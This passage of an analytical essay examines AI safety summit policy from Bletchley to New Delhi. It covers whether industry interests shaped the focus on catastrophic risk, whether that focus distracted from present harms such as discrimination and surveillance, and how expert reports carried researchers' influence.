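Some academics thought industry was behind the emphasis on catastrophe at Bletchley. Felipe Thomaz, a marketing scholar at Oxford, called the summit and President Biden's October 2023 executive order the product of an "incredibly successful year-long lobbying effort" by the largest AI companies. He argued that these companies feared small competitors, and that requiring government approval before release would keep those competitors out. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the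 UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the computer scientist Peta Masters worried that leading developers gained from "hyping the dangers" because it kept them "in the driver's seat" for future decisions.

Thomaz's version doesn't match what governments did. The Bletchley Declaration didn't require anyone to get approval for anything, and the executive order required developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests. Neither created a licensing system or any other new barrier for small start-ups, so if the companies lobbied for licensing to protect themselves, they didn't get it.

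Masters' version is harder to dismiss because it concerns who gets to advise. Chief executives met the prime minister before the summit, and the Seoul commitments later let companies set their own thresholds. In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) raises the question of power for existential risk studies as a whole, a small field that is growing fast with money from wealthy individuals and foundations. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Avila finds that OpenAI presented AI both as a solution to humanity's greatest problems and as a possible catastrophe. Both descriptions make a company that builds such systems look important.

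Some evidence counts against explaining the wording by industry self-interest. In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, Daniel Castro attacked the declaration for making existential risk respectable, which he thought would damage both the United States and AI. His think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, has warned against precautionary rules for AI. Someone so friendly to the industry should have welcomed the wording if it plainly served the industry as a whole, though it could still have served a few leading firms at the expense of others. Frazier adds that the AI safety community includes people who build AI and would lose most from onerous regulation, which makes pure self-interest a poor explanation of their warnings.

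Comparing the declarations over time reveals more than either side's guess about motives. In 2023 critics thought the declaration served companies because it dwelt on catastrophe. In 2026 Amba Kak called the New Delhi agenda "AI-industry approved", although that declaration didn't mention risk at all. The two declarations are alike in that neither imposed a duty on any company.

Peter Kyle's career in British politics supports the same conclusion. As an opposition spokesman in 2023, he said that Sunak's refusal to rush was "not good enough" and called for binding requirements on developers. As technology secretary from 2024, he did not introduce the promised law. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that one reason may have been fear of losing investment from companies that could easily move elsewhere. Company interests therefore explain the missing duties better than they explain the word "catastrophic".

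### Did it draw attention from present harms?

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak about the coming summit. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and trade union federations from Britain, the United States and Europe among the signatories. They objected that the summit was a "closed door event" and that it concentrated on remote risks from systems built by the same corporations that were trying to shape the rules. To them, the dangers of AI included losing a job because of an algorithm or being refused a fair loan because of a postcode.

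Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that the summit, by defining safety around existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism, effectively ignored the technical and legal remedies for known harms that researchers had spent a decade developing. His Oxford colleague Lulu Shi called the focus on extinction dangerous because it drew attention away from surveillance that already punished marginalised groups. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* accepted that governments should consider novel risks, but argued that those who get attention also get power.

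Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, connected the critique to the researchers themselves. Ahmed feared that a few well-funded communities would crowd out other ideas of safety, including those about errors that deny people state benefits or asylum. But the essay places the feared catastrophe hundreds of years away, while the governments at Bletchley thought it urgent to understand the risks.

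Defenders of the summit replied that it was never meant to cover everything. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that the British government had defined the scope precisely as the safety of the most advanced foundation models. According to RUSI, this focus complemented work on wider social issues at the UN, OECD, G20 and elsewhere. Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management at Oxford who did not share the fear of killer robots, thought the alternative to Bletchley "was nothing at all". The declaration also covers bias and privacy.

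The claim about attention is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about present harms.

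This is good evidence that ordinary readers can hold both concerns at once. It is weaker evidence about ministers, who have limited time and staff, or about a two-day summit with a fixed number of seats. Kate Bell of the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, complained mainly about seats.

Paris provides a rough test at the level of governments. If talk of catastrophe had been crowding out present harms, the present harms should have gained space once the hosts removed that talk. They gained very little in Paris and even less in New Delhi. Both kinds of harm lost prominence together, which suggests that they were displaced mainly by the promise of growth.

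### Expert reports as a channel of influence

AI risk researchers have had more lasting influence on the scientific reports than on the declarations, partly because experts write the *International AI Safety Report*. They also have the final say over its content, so a new summit host can't remove a chapter.

Robert Trager of Oxford hoped in 2023 that the report would play a role like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which can soften the wording but makes the result harder for them to disown later. The AI report lacks this advantage because governments do not have to accept any of it, so they can ignore its findings without explaining why.

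Influence over a report also depends on who is allowed to write it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues) says the first safety report achieved a great deal quickly, but had a narrow scope, a limited set of stakeholders and a short initial mandate. The UN panel that followed covers far more subjects and regions. This breadth gives its warnings more authority among governments and AI risk researchers a smaller share of the seats, though Bengio leads both efforts.

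Other institutions have also carried on some of the researchers' ideas. According to Velasco and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the commitments companies made at the summits. Rachovitsa describes how the OECD came to run the G7 code of conduct's reporting system, and many of the companies from the Seoul summit take part in it. The OECD, which has an older approach to risk management, took over some of the work on advanced AI without adding any mention of catastrophe to its own Principles.

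The two kinds of document treat the same ideas differently. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlighted dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments like those the companies made in Seoul. Vaishnaw also called global frameworks for managing risk "still immature" and wanted governments to close the gaps in evidence alongside innovation. A week after the report came out, the draft declaration for India's own summit contained a finished paragraph on security that mentioned neither thresholds nor risk.
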